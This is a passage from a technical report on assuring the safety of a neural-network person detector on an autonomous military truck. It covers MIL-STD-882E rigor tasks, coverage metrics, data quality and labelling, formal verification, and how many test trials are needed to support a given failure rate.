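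Training usually starts from random weights and uses the pictures in a random order, so retraining can produce a different network. The team can address this by testing the exact weights file it will install and treating any retrained network as new software.

Computers round most fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in a different order can therefore produce a slightly different score. This changes the truck's behaviour only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold, but the team should still run its final tests on the truck's own processor. Delseny and colleagues also mention response times, which can vary even when the output is the same.

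Many language models are designed to include random choice in generating text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Developers can switch this off by always taking the most probable piece, although rounding can still change which piece is selected when the top probabilities are nearly equal. The truck's network has no random selection step.

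Learning in service conflicts most directly with MIL-STD-882E. Before anyone accepts a risk, the programme must give the government the system configuration that supports the decision, and the government keeps it for the life of the system. If the truck updated its model weights every night, the configuration on file would be out of date the next morning. Nolte and colleagues treat one form of such learning as a separate category of problem and note that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves retraining in service open to "other requirements".

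A frozen network follows fixed arithmetic, but a slight change in the picture can change its output considerably, so the truck's team has to accept some unpredictability. Kroll and Berzins point out that even a system with deterministic rules should count as partly random once it receives real-world inputs, and that anyone who wants to ignore the variation has to justify doing so. For the defect report, the team should save the original camera pictures and the network's exact weights. It can then replay the miss and vary the mechanic's posture, the light and the distance to find out how many similar people the truck would also miss.

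## Level-of-rigor tasks that fail on neural networks and their proposed replacements

The truck's network has a software criticality index (SwCI) of 1, so the team has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and then test it in depth. The JS-SSA guide expands this requirement, one line in MIL-STD-882E, into dozens of tasks and marks the indices at which each applies. Some of these tasks work for a neural network, others are impossible, and a few are so easy that completing them shows almost nothing.

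### What each task can still show

Requirements analysis is still worth doing, because reviewers can check that "detect people" comes with distances, postures, light levels and a maximum miss rate. For SwCI 1 to 3, the guide requires them to trace those requirements to the software, but such a trace is not useful for the network. In ordinary code, "stop if the scanner reports an obstacle" leads to a few identifiable lines. In the network, nearly every weight contributes to the score for nearly every picture, and training adjusts the same weights for crouching people, standing people and empty roads, so a complete trace would link every requirement to every weight.

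According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples replace the written specification for a learned component. The examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible input. The team can at least trace each requirement to the training and test images that represent it.

Architecture analysis remains the most useful of these tasks for neural networks because it examines the system around the network. Reviewers can check that the brakes engage if the network's output is late, that less critical software cannot overwrite the network's memory, and that the processor keeps up under load.

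In design analysis, reviewers can examine the choices people made but not the rule the network learned. For example, a crouching mechanic 0.8 metres tall spans about 2.3 degrees at a distance of 20 metres. If the camera has 18 pixels per degree, the mechanic is about 41 pixels tall, and if the network first shrinks each picture to a quarter of its height, only about 10 pixels remain. Reviewers can decide that this is too few without inspecting the weights. But for SwCI 1, the guide also calls for verifying that every variable in a safety-critical module has a predefined behaviour, which the team cannot do for the weights because nobody defined in advance what each one does.

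Code analysis can find mistakes in the program that runs the network. For example, a careful reviewer could notice that the training pictures stored colours in the order red, green, blue, while the truck's camera software supplies blue, green, red. This mismatch would produce no error message, but the truck would probably detect fewer people. Reviewers must also look for unintended functionality, but they won't find the network's by reading code because it is in the weights.

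Of the level-of-rigor tasks, safety-specific testing carries over best to neural networks. The guide calls for tests with zero, invalid and out-of-bounds values, so the team can feed the network a black frame, a frozen frame or half a frame. But these tests don't cover an unusual picture, such as a soldier in a rain poncho, because every pixel in it has a valid brightness. With ordinary code, testers can also check one value from a range that the code handles the same way. Nobody knows which pictures a network handles the same way, so the team needs many more tests and a statistical argument about what the results show.

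### Code coverage on the stop rule and on the network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The guide requires tests to run every statement for SwCI 1 to 3. For SwCI 1 and 2, tests must also make each condition and each decision come out both true and false. SwCI 1 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can independently change the decision.

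The truck's stop rule shows why engineers value MC/DC. The truck should stop if the network's score is above the threshold, OR the scanner reports an obstacle, OR the network's output is late. Suppose a programmer types AND instead of the second OR, so the scanner counts only when the output is also late. One test with all three conditions true and one with all false satisfy the weaker criterion, and the faulty code passes both. MC/DC takes four tests, one with every condition false and one with each condition true on its own. The test with only the scanner condition true exposes the mistake, because the truck fails to stop.

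The code that runs the network has few decisions like this. A typical neuron passes on its total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which the program can do with one line repeated for every neuron. A single camera picture makes some totals positive and others negative, so it can run every line and take both branches. Because the decision has only one condition, the same picture also achieves full MC/DC. A network with random weights would get the same full coverage, even though it could not reliably detect anyone.

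An analyst could instead treat every neuron as a separate decision. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that full coverage is then either trivial or intractable, depending on the type of neuron. It is trivial for neurons that use tanh, a smooth function with no branches. ReLU neurons, which output either zero or a positive value, do branch, and 300 of them have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off, too many to test.

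Researchers have proposed measures between these extremes. Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) treats it as a counterpart of statement coverage. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC by looking for tests in which a neuron in one layer independently affects a neuron in the next. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for one variant of this approach grows roughly with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons, so 10,000 pictures and a million neurons would take on the order of 10²⁰ steps.

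The coverage results would be hard to use even with unlimited computing power. A programmer writes a condition to separate situations that matter, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle", so an untested condition means an untested situation. Nobody assigns a situation to an individual neuron, so the team learns little from finding that no test activated it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey that includes studies of whether coverage correlates with error detection, robustness and fairness, describes the empirical evidence as generally "discouraging".

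The team should still complete the coverage tasks for the camera driver, the image preprocessing code, the timer and the stop rule. It should report the network's coverage separately, because the network easily reaches 100% and a combined figure could hide gaps in the coverage of the other code.

### The Navy's fourteen tasks

Bruce Nagy's fourteen tasks for the Navy are the most detailed public replacement. They cover five stages of development: requirements (R), architecture (A), algorithm design (D), algorithm coding (C) and testing (T). The table combines the task list and stage assignments from Nagy's slides. Nagy's public documents name tasks 10 to 14 without defining them, so the table gives the usual meaning of those terms.

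| Task | Stages | What the team asks or does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI function type | R | Does the function depend on approximations or samples? |
| 2. Need for AI | R | Why is AI a better fit than conventional code? |
| 3. Need for autonomy | R | Why does the function need this much autonomy? |
| 4. Development practices | R, A, T | Do the data match the mission, and what happens when inputs are faulty? |
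| 5. Training set alignment test | R, A, C | Do the most important features occur most often in the training data? |
| 6. Source-to-attribute ratios | R, A, C | What share of the examples contain the main features? |
| 7. Data generation practices | R, A, C | Are there enough data, with enough noise and clutter? |
| 8. k-fold variation | R, T | Did someone set aside random test data before any developer used them? |
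| 9. Missing and sparse data tables | R, D, T | How well should the function work when features are absent, and how well does it? |
| 10. Confusion matrix | D, T | Count how often the network mistakes each class for another |
| 11. Area under a performance curve | D, C, T | Summarise how errors change as the threshold moves |
| 12. Bias, variance and the "sweet spot" | D | Balance underfitting against overfitting |
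| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis format | D, C, T | Record how wrong outputs could cause hazards |
| 14. Algorithm development practices | D, C, T | Discuss practices (no public questions) |

The number of tasks depends on how much confidence the programme needs. At level 1, the team does all fourteen tasks at every stage shown, for a total of 32 reviews. Level 2 includes every task but leaves out the coding stage. Level 3 also leaves out algorithm design, and level 4 also leaves out architecture. Levels 3 and 4 both keep tasks 1 to 9 and 11, although the slides are inconsistent about task 10. Level 5 has only tasks 1 to 4, at the requirements stage.

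These cuts closely follow MIL-STD-882E, in which SwCI 2 drops code analysis and SwCI 3 also drops design analysis. A programme that adopts the tasks should still write down which confidence level each index requires; the truck's network would need level 1.

### The AI development plan

The first nine tasks feed an AI development plan, which the contractor would deliver to the government. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, divides it into five documents:

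1. **AI justification report.** This contains the answers to tasks 1 to 3.
2. **Best practices report.** The contractor states whether the data come from one source, several separate sources or a mixture, and answers questions about the data. One is how many operational use cases the team turned into requirements for training data.
3. **Measurement report.** This contains the results of tasks 5 and 6.
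4. **Test and evaluation readiness report.** The contractor shows that testers have data no developer has seen, and that it can match each version of the network to the data that produced it. Nagy suggests reserving all real data for testing if they are scarce.
5. **Missing and sparse class tables.** The contractor sets numerical goals and later fills in a matching table of results.

For task 5, the truck's team would rank features of a person, such as a head or an upright outline, first by importance and then by how often they appear in the pictures. It would then score the agreement between the two rankings out of 10. Nagy gives an example that scores 8.3 and suggests that it might be reasonable to expect more than 5, or even 7.5.

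Task 6 uses two ratios. The first is the share of listed features that the team calls primary, so four out of ten gives 0.4. The second is the share of pictures that show the primary features, so 90% gives 0.9. The team plots the pair on a grid with green, yellow and red zones that it drew beforehand. If the pair falls in the red zone, the team has to explain how something else will supervise the network when the unexpected happens.

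These measurements suit the fictional delivery robots Nagy developed them on, because the robots' data had 17 named attributes. A camera image has no such list, so someone would have to mark the features by hand, and the network might rely on different ones. A high alignment score could also hide the problem of the crouching mechanic, since an upright outline may be both the most important and the most common feature.

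Other tasks need stricter wording before a contract cites them. A team can complete a task to "discuss and document" its practices without improving them. The area under a performance curve averages over all thresholds, but the truck uses only one, so a network with a better area could miss more people in service. The programme should ask for the miss rate at the truck's threshold.

The plan's main strength is that it makes a contractor put awkward facts in writing early. Nagy acknowledges that even if every answer is satisfactory, the network has no training for complete surprises, and concludes that its behaviour in such cases "cannot be trusted".

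### Other proposed processes

ECSS, through which European space agencies and companies write standards for space projects, takes a more cautious position in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It says its software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, and that engineers cannot use them to verify machine learning for critical applications. The handbook gives guidelines on data, training and testing, and on surrounding the learned function with a "safety cage" of other functions. It excludes Category A software, the most critical class, whereas Nagy adds tasks as criticality rises. By analogy, the handbook would not cover the version of the truck in which only the network can command a stop.

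The truck is closer to the systems that Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, have in mind. They are engineers at A-P-T Research, a safety company in Alabama. In their process, a level-of-rigor analysis first sets the depth of four further analyses:

- how the network's results affect the rest of the system
- where the system may operate, and what keeps it there
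- the origin, quality and quantity of the data
- the network itself, including whether it has too few or too many layers

The team then identifies which wrong outputs could cause a mishap and reduces the risk by improving the data or adding guardrails, usually software limits on what the network can command.

Devoid and Middendorf do not list tasks for each level of rigor, so two contractors could follow the process and do very different amounts of work. They also base part of their case on AI being nondeterministic, which poorly describes a network with frozen weights. Their staffing advice is more useful. They say the safety team needs people with experience in statistics, because software engineers may not know how to judge training data.

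The National Academies propose organising the work by scenario. Engineers would divide the operating domain into situations, such as a person crouching beside a parked trailer at dusk, and set an accuracy target for each. A separate verification team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. This approach addresses a weakness in Nagy's measurements, because training that minimises average error tends to leave models less accurate on rare cases. The committee concludes that, under current practice, machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards" for this reason.

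For the truck, a sensible combination would be scenario targets and a separate test team, with Nagy's first nine tasks as the contractor's paperwork.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a property for every input in a defined set. For an image network, the property is usually local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel in a given picture changes by more than a small amount.

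A two-pixel example shows how a proof works and why it gets hard. Pixel x₁ varies from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. One neuron computes A = 2x₁ − x₂ and another computes B = x₁. The score is A − 2B + 0.8, and the truck stops if the score is above 0.4.

1. A lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and B lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Combining the worst cases gives a lowest score of 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.1, so the tool cannot yet prove that the truck stops.
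3. That estimate is too pessimistic, because A and B depend on the same x₁. The score simplifies to 0.8 − x₂, which is never below 0.5.
4. A tool that does not spot this can divide the range of x₁ into eight pieces. The lowest estimate then rises to 0.45, and the proof succeeds.

Dividing each of a million pixel ranges in two would create 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ cases. Real tools use much more efficient methods, but size remains a problem. A well-known test case is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with only five inputs and 300 neurons. The National Academies concluded that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks.

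Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition again compared tools for scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tools may therefore become able to verify larger networks.

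The more basic limit is the property being proved, and faster tools would not remove it. The team could prove that the truck still stops for one photographed mechanic if every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. But a different mechanic, or the same one facing the other way, changes the pixels far more, and nobody can write a formula for "every picture that contains a person". The property may also be false. The National Academies report that networks on a standard benchmark stay accurate on little more than 70% of pictures under small deliberate changes, and a tool cannot prove the property for the rest.

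Formal verification is much more useful for a small network with meaningful inputs. If the truck had a learned speed controller with inputs for distance, speed and slope, the team could try to prove that the controller never accelerates the truck towards an obstacle less than 7.5 metres away. The proof would show that the controller meets a real safety requirement for every combination of inputs in the stated range.

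### Interpretability as design inspection

Interpretability methods try to show how a network reaches its outputs, commonly by marking the parts of a picture that most affected the score. The National Academies want such tools because networks can learn shortcuts. One network for telling bears from dogs relied on background snow as evidence of a bear. The truck's network might similarly rely on reflective vests to detect people, and then miss a visitor in a dark coat. A code reviewer cannot see this kind of unintended functionality.

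Inspecting a network this way still differs from inspecting a design, because a design reviewer compares the design with what the engineers intended. Engineers don't choose a meaning for each neuron, so *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* describes the search for that meaning as reverse engineering. A marked picture gives the team a hypothesis about one output, and the next picture may lead to a different hypothesis.

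The team therefore has to test each hypothesis. If the marks cluster on reflective vests, it can edit the vests out of 1,000 pictures and rerun the network. A rise in misses from one to 50 would be strong evidence of a shortcut, and more useful to a reviewer than the marks. If misses did not rise, that would rule out the vests as a shortcut, but it would not rule out others. The National Academies recommend similar tests with altered backgrounds, and say test data and explanation tools still need to improve. For now, interpretability can help the team choose tests, but it cannot replace design analysis for SwCI 1.

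### Whether the tasks reduce mishaps

No published study appears to show that completing any of these task lists lowers mishap rates. Nagy's evidence comes from a simulated delivery service and includes no mishap data, and Devoid and Middendorf report no outcomes. The National Academies found that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needs new standards and testing methods.

The evidence that level-of-rigor tasks work is better for conventional software, but still limited. MIL-STD-882E calls hazard analysis and these tasks "essential in reducing the likelihood" that software will start a chain of events leading to a mishap, but it gives no mishap data. The JS-SSA guide labels its code walkthroughs and coverage tests "best practice" based on professional agreement and peer review, not measured results. Airliner software goes through comparable tasks and has an excellent record,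 but airliners also have trained pilots, strict maintenance and thorough accident investigations, so nobody can say how much of that record is due to code coverage.

Conventional level-of-rigor tasks correct software faults through a clear mechanism. A reviewer finds a mistaken AND in a stop rule, a programmer corrects it, and a test confirms the repair. A review of a neural network's training data may find a gap, but the team has to retrain the network and test it again to learn whether filling the gap helped.

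Mishap counts from the truck would not settle the question, because a fleet that met its target would probably never fail to stop. A more practical experiment would give several pairs of teams the same pictures and budget, and have one team in each pair complete the fourteen tasks. Researchers could then count the people each network misses on a base that none of the teams had seen.

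## Checking training data in place of code

Reviewers cannot tell how a neural network will behave by reading its code, so several Army engineers propose checking its training data. Carter (2023), in *Proposing the Use of Hazard Analysis for Machine Learning Data Sets*, states that the data set determines a learned model's behaviour. Carter also asks for "learning assurance", meaning checks on how the team designs, trains and tests the network. Together, the data checks and learning assurance are meant to make up for tasks that can no longer be done, such as tracing detailed requirements to code.

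In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues from the Army's armaments centre and its contractors argue that the rigor in MIL-STD-882E can extend to data. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires "acceptable data" for training and validation, according to Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), but the difficulty is deciding what is acceptable.

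### From the hazard to a data set

The work has five steps:

1. Write data requirements from the hazards and the operating domain. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns against working backwards from whatever data are available. For the truck, one requirement might be 500 pictures of crouching people, showing at least 50 different people 5 to 30 metres away, with a third of the pictures taken at dusk.
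2. Collect and label the pictures. The instructions must define a person, because KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes, puts sitting people in a separate class from pedestrians. A network trained only on its pedestrian labels could learn to treat a sitting soldier as background.
3. Measure the quality of the data before training. Schumeg and Werner (2023), in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, say that a data set must be complete and certified by then.
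4. Keep the test data separate. Neighbouring pictures from one video are almost identical, so the team should split its data by day, place and person instead of picture by picture. Like the National Academies, IET suggests separate teams for development and testing. If developers adjust the network after seeing its test results, they need new test data.
5. Control versions and record origins. For each picture, the team records the date, place, camera and labeller, and for each network, the exact data set that trained it. If one labeller turns out to have ignored everyone beyond 15 metres, the team can then find the affected pictures and networks. A buyer cannot do this if a vendor keeps its data secret. These records also help when someone has poisoned the data, meaning altered them deliberately.

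The first step is harder than it looks, because conditions combine. A modest list for the truck might have six factors.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching, lying, carrying a load | 5 |
| Clothing | Uniform, work clothes, reflective vest, dark coat, rain poncho | 5 |
| Light | Daylight, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
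| Concealment | None, legs hidden, one side hidden, only the head visible | 4 |
| Distance | Near, middle, far | 3 |

These give 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 4,800 combinations. At 100 pictures each, the team needs 480,000. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) describes a labelling project in which drawing one box around a person took about 44 seconds. At that rate, drawing one box per picture would take almost 5,900 hours. Adding six directions the person might face would multiply the combinations, pictures and hours by six.

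Software testers often reduce such lists by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Here, 25 well-chosen scenes can do that. But "crouching" and "rain poncho" might then appear together only once, in daylight, and the training data would include no crouching person in a poncho at dusk. The hazard analysis has to identify which combinations of three or more values matter.

Waiting for those combinations to occur naturally won't work. Suppose one encounter in 500 involves a crouching person, one in 50 a poncho and one in 10 dusk. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 250,000 encounters. A fleet of 50 trucks has only 10,000 encounters in its whole service. The team would have to stage the scenes or simulate them. IET cautions that simulated data are only as representative as the model that generates them. It also warns that more data are not always better,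 since a network can over-train on expected scenes and handle unusual ones badly.

### The armaments centre's quality measures

The armaments centre's work uses six measures from *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022). Each normally runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The example below has 1,000 pictures, and for each one the team has recorded four features: light, weather, distance and camera.

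| Measure | How to calculate it | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | 1 minus the share of entries that need renaming so that each thing has one name, averaged over the features | 80 entries say "wet" instead of "rain" | 0.98 |
| Completeness | Share of feature entries that are not missing | 200 of 4,000 are blank | 0.95 |
| Feature accuracy | For categories, the share of correct entries; for numbers, 1 minus average error ÷ average true value | Distances average 20 metres and are wrong by 1 metre on average | 0.95 for distance |
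| Target accuracy | The same calculation for the labels | 30 labels are wrong | 0.97 |
| Uniqueness | (Unique records − 1) ÷ (all records − 1) | 100 records are exact copies | 0.90 |
| Target class balance | 1 when all classes are the same size, falling as they become less equal | 500 pictures with a person and 500 without | 1 |

"Completeness" is the most misleading name on this list, because it means that no entries are blank, not that the data cover the operating domain. A thousand different pictures could show only standing people and empty roads in bright sunshine and still score 1 on every measure. Uniqueness has a similar weakness. It counts only exact copies as duplicates, so ten nearly identical pictures from one second of video all count as unique.

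The measures suit tables of data better than pictures. Budach and colleagues deliberately damaged such tables and tested 15 algorithms on them. They found that the same poor data affected models differently, so a minimum score that works for one network may not suit another. Werner and colleagues suggest setting a separate minimum for each system and deliberately damaging data to simulate a failing sensor. The truck's team could do this by adding mud or blur to its test pictures.

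### The safety score

Accuracy treats every error alike. The armaments centre therefore also proposes a safety score, which Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models*, devised for software that detects computer intrusions:

Safety score = (w₁ × TP + w₂ × TN) ÷ (w₁ × TP + w₂ × TN + w₃ × FP + w₄ × FN)

For the truck, TP is the number of pictures in which the network correctly detects a person, TN the number it correctly treats as empty, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weights represent how much each outcome matters and add up to 1.

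In *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, Petty (2025) shows how weights might be derived from the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E. The illustrative values are 0.90 for Catastrophic, 0.09 for Critical, 0.009 for Marginal and 0.001 for Negligible. Petty gives a false alarm the largest weight, which could make sense for a weapon that might fire at the wrong target. For the truck, a miss should have the largest weight. Somebody has to judge which error is worse, because both can fall in the same severity category. A false alarm that causes a fatal rear-end crash is also Catastrophic.

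Suppose the team assigns 0.90 to misses, 0.09 to false alarms, 0.009 to correct detections and 0.001 to pictures correctly classified as empty. It then tests two networks on 100 pictures with a person and 900 without.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% |
| Safety score | 1.71 ÷ 10.71 = 0.16 | 1.742 ÷ 7.052 = 0.25 |

Network B correctly gets the higher score, even though its accuracy is lower. But if the team adds 9,000 easy pictures of empty roads and network A gets them all right, network A's score rises from 0.16 to 0.54, although it still misses one person in ten. Petty's enhanced version fixes this by using error rates and the proportion of pictures expected to contain a person in service.

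Another defect is that correct results also have a "cost", and raising it improves the score. If the team sets that cost to zero, which seems natural, every network that makes an error scores zero. The score also does not convert into a probability level, so the hazard record still needs the miss rate.

### Data hazard analysis

Carter proposes a data hazard analysis, preferably before collection begins, so that the team can collect the most safety-critical pictures first. The analysis identifies which gaps in the data could lead to a death, which a count of pictures does not show. One form is a data failure modes and effects analysis (data FMEA). Analysts start with the system's hazards, the data requirements and the planned sources. They then ask how each attribute or source could be wrong or absent, what the network would do as a result and which hazard would follow. Unlike the ML FMEA,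 which covers the steps of development, the data FMEA covers the contents of the data.

| Data item | What could be wrong | Effect on the network | Hazard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture | Almost nobody is crouching | Low scores for crouching people | Truck drives towards a mechanic | Stage more scenes |
| Labels | Nobody marked people half hidden by trailers | Network learns to ignore them | Truck drives towards a soldier stepping out | Have a second person label these pictures |
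| Camera | All night pictures come from an older camera | Unreliable scores from the new camera at night | Truck misses people at night | Record again with the new camera |

Carter points analysts to CV-HAZOP, an existing list of 1,469 entries in which computer-vision experts recorded what can go wrong in a scene or camera, with the consequences and risks. The team can check its data against the list and fill any gaps, perhaps with simulated pictures, or add a system requirement that reduces the risk. It should tell the certification authority about any gaps that remain.

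Green lists data hazard assessment and data FMEA among the new analyses that system safety teams may have to perform. Carter offers the method for discussion and reports no trial of it, so nobody knows how many dangerous gaps it would find.

### How often labels are wrong

Even famous data sets contain many label errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had five people check each flagged example selected for review. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of drawings. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels the algorithm did not flag.

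Those data sets mostly have one label for a whole picture or text. The truck's network needs training images with a box around every person, and people are easy to overlook. When Penquitt and colleagues rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, they found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Automatic checks missed up to 66% of these errors.

A larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), relabelled four data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts then checked a sample of the pictures for objects that the old and new labels had missed. The last column of the table gives the number of objects missing from the original labels as a percentage of the original number of labels. It counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall that the new labels identified with high confidence.

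| Data set | Objects missing from original labels | Still missing after relabelling | Larger, clearer objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

The KITTI figure of 41.5% overstates carelessness, since it includes areas that the original labellers had marked "don't care". Most of the missing objects were small, but some people the truck must detect also appear small in the image. The crouching mechanic 20 metres away is only about 41 pixels tall. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a separate group corrected 97 KITTI pictures and added 430 boxes, more than four per picture.

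Missing labels can make a dangerous network look safe. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the truck's test pictures and the labellers overlook 40 of them, mostly people in shadow. The network misses one of the 960 labelled people and 20 of the 40 unlabelled people. The measured miss rate is about 0.1%, but the true rate is 2.1%, because the test doesn't count an error when the network misses someone the labellers also missed.

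Penquitt and colleagues found that better labels changed the models' scores but left their rankings largely stable, so flawed labels may be good enough for choosing between two networks. The truck's team also needs an accurate miss rate, so it should pay several independent labellers to label its test pictures, even if it cannot afford to do the same for all its training pictures.

### The same data can produce different networks

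*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) provides the strongest evidence against relying on data alone. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random seed used in training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

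The researchers found a similar problem in a medical system. They trained ten versions of a network that looks for eye disease, again differing only in their random starting points, and tested them on pictures from a camera type not used in training. Their performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. The truck's programme could face the same problem if its camera supplier changed the lens or sensor.

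These networks date from 2020, and heavy pixelation is an extreme test. Adding pixelated pictures to the training data might well have narrowed the differences, but a team can only add conditions it has thought of. The studies also measured performance on test pictures, not accidents in service. Werner and colleagues cite guidance that lists data mistakes as a contributor to documented accidents, but that guidance covers data in safety-related systems generally and does not show how many mishaps better training data would prevent.

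### What good data can rule out

Good data can rule out some explanations for a failure. If the network still misses the mechanic after training on hundreds of different crouching people with carefully checked labels, a lack of examples is an unlikely cause. If the test set is properly separate from the training set, the network also can't have scored well only because it had already seen the same scenes.

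But data checks do not show what rule the network learned, or how it will respond to a combination that nobody listed. They also cannot find a mistake in the code that runs the network, so the truck's team should both check the data and analyze the code.

The team could train five networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare how many people each misses at dusk, in rain and with a different camera. This would show how much the networks' behavior depends on chance. If one network misses twice as many people at dusk as another, the training data are not enough to determine how the truck will behave at dusk. The team should add dusk pictures and repeat the comparison, then test the network it chooses on pictures that were not used to choose it.

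## Estimating the probability of failure from tests

The fault tree gives the truck's team a target of at most 5 failures to stop per million encounters with a person, but the team does not yet know whether the network meets that target. To find out, the team has to put people or realistic dummies in front of the truck, count the misses and work out what it can conclude from the count.

### What a clean test proves

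If the network misses one person in 1,000 and the trials are independent, the chance that it detects n people in a row is 0.999ⁿ. For 2,995 people, that chance is just under 5%, and it is even lower if the miss rate is higher. If the team runs 2,995 trials without a miss, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000.

For any failure probability p and confidence C, the team sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for the number of trials:

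n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence, the team therefore needs about 3 ÷ p clean trials, or about 3 million to support a failure rate of one in a million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, while supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

A network that misses only one person in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing this test by missing at least one person in 2,995 trials. The team could allow one miss if it ran about 4,700 trials, or two if it ran about 6,300. It has to choose the number of trials and allowed misses before it starts, since a team that extends the test after each failure will pass too many bad networks.

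### From trials to probability levels

A mishap must have a lifetime probability below one in a million to be rated Improbable. If a truck on a busy base meets people 10,000 times in its life, about once every two hours, and every miss causes a mishap, the lifetime probability is roughly 10,000 times the miss rate. The miss rate therefore has to be below one in 10 billion. Supporting that rate takes 30 billion trials without a miss. The test would last 57,000 years at one staged encounter a minute, day and night.

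The network's target is easier to meet for the truck in the earlier fault tree, because that truck encounters people only 200 times in its lifetime. A second safeguard makes the target easier still. The last column of the table assumes a laser scanner stops the truck for 99 of every 100 people the network misses.

| Lifetime probability to support | Clean trials, 10,000 encounters | Clean trials, 200 encounters | Clean trials, 200 encounters and scanner |
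|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻¹ (Probable or better) | 300,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Below 10⁻² (Occasional or better) | 3 million | 60,000 | 600 |
| Below 10⁻³ (Remote or better) | 30 million | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (Improbable) | 30 billion | 600 million | 6 million |

The last column requires fewer encounters, but the team also has to show that the scanner catches 99 out of 100 people the network misses. To do this, it has to test the scanner on people the network has missed, not on a random sample. By the same formula, it needs 299 of them, all caught by the scanner. If the network misses one person in 2,000, the rate it needs for Remote, finding 299 misses will take about 600,000 encounters, as many as the team would have needed to test both detectors together.

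The team can save trials only if it has some other reason to believe the scanner does not share the network's weaknesses. It could stage scenes that the network performs poorly on, such as people crouching or wearing ponchos, and test the scanner on those. This is sensible, but it works only if those scenes resemble the ones in which the network will miss people in service.

Reducing exposure is a safer way to cut the number of trials. If a fence reduced the encounters in a truck's life from 200 to two, the target for Remote would allow a failure probability per encounter 100 times higher, and the team could check how well the fence works by counting the people who get past it.

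The assumption that every miss causes a mishap is pessimistic, because some people will jump out of the way. If half of them did, the team would need half as many trials. But staff who have learned to trust the truck may not be watching it, so the team would also need evidence that half of them would jump clear.

### Why 3,000 pictures may be worth 59

The formula requires independent trials, and video frames are nowhere near independent. Suppose the team tests the network on 3,000 frames from 30 clips, with 100 frames in each. If the correlation between results within a clip is 0.5, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of frames per clip and ρ is the correlation:

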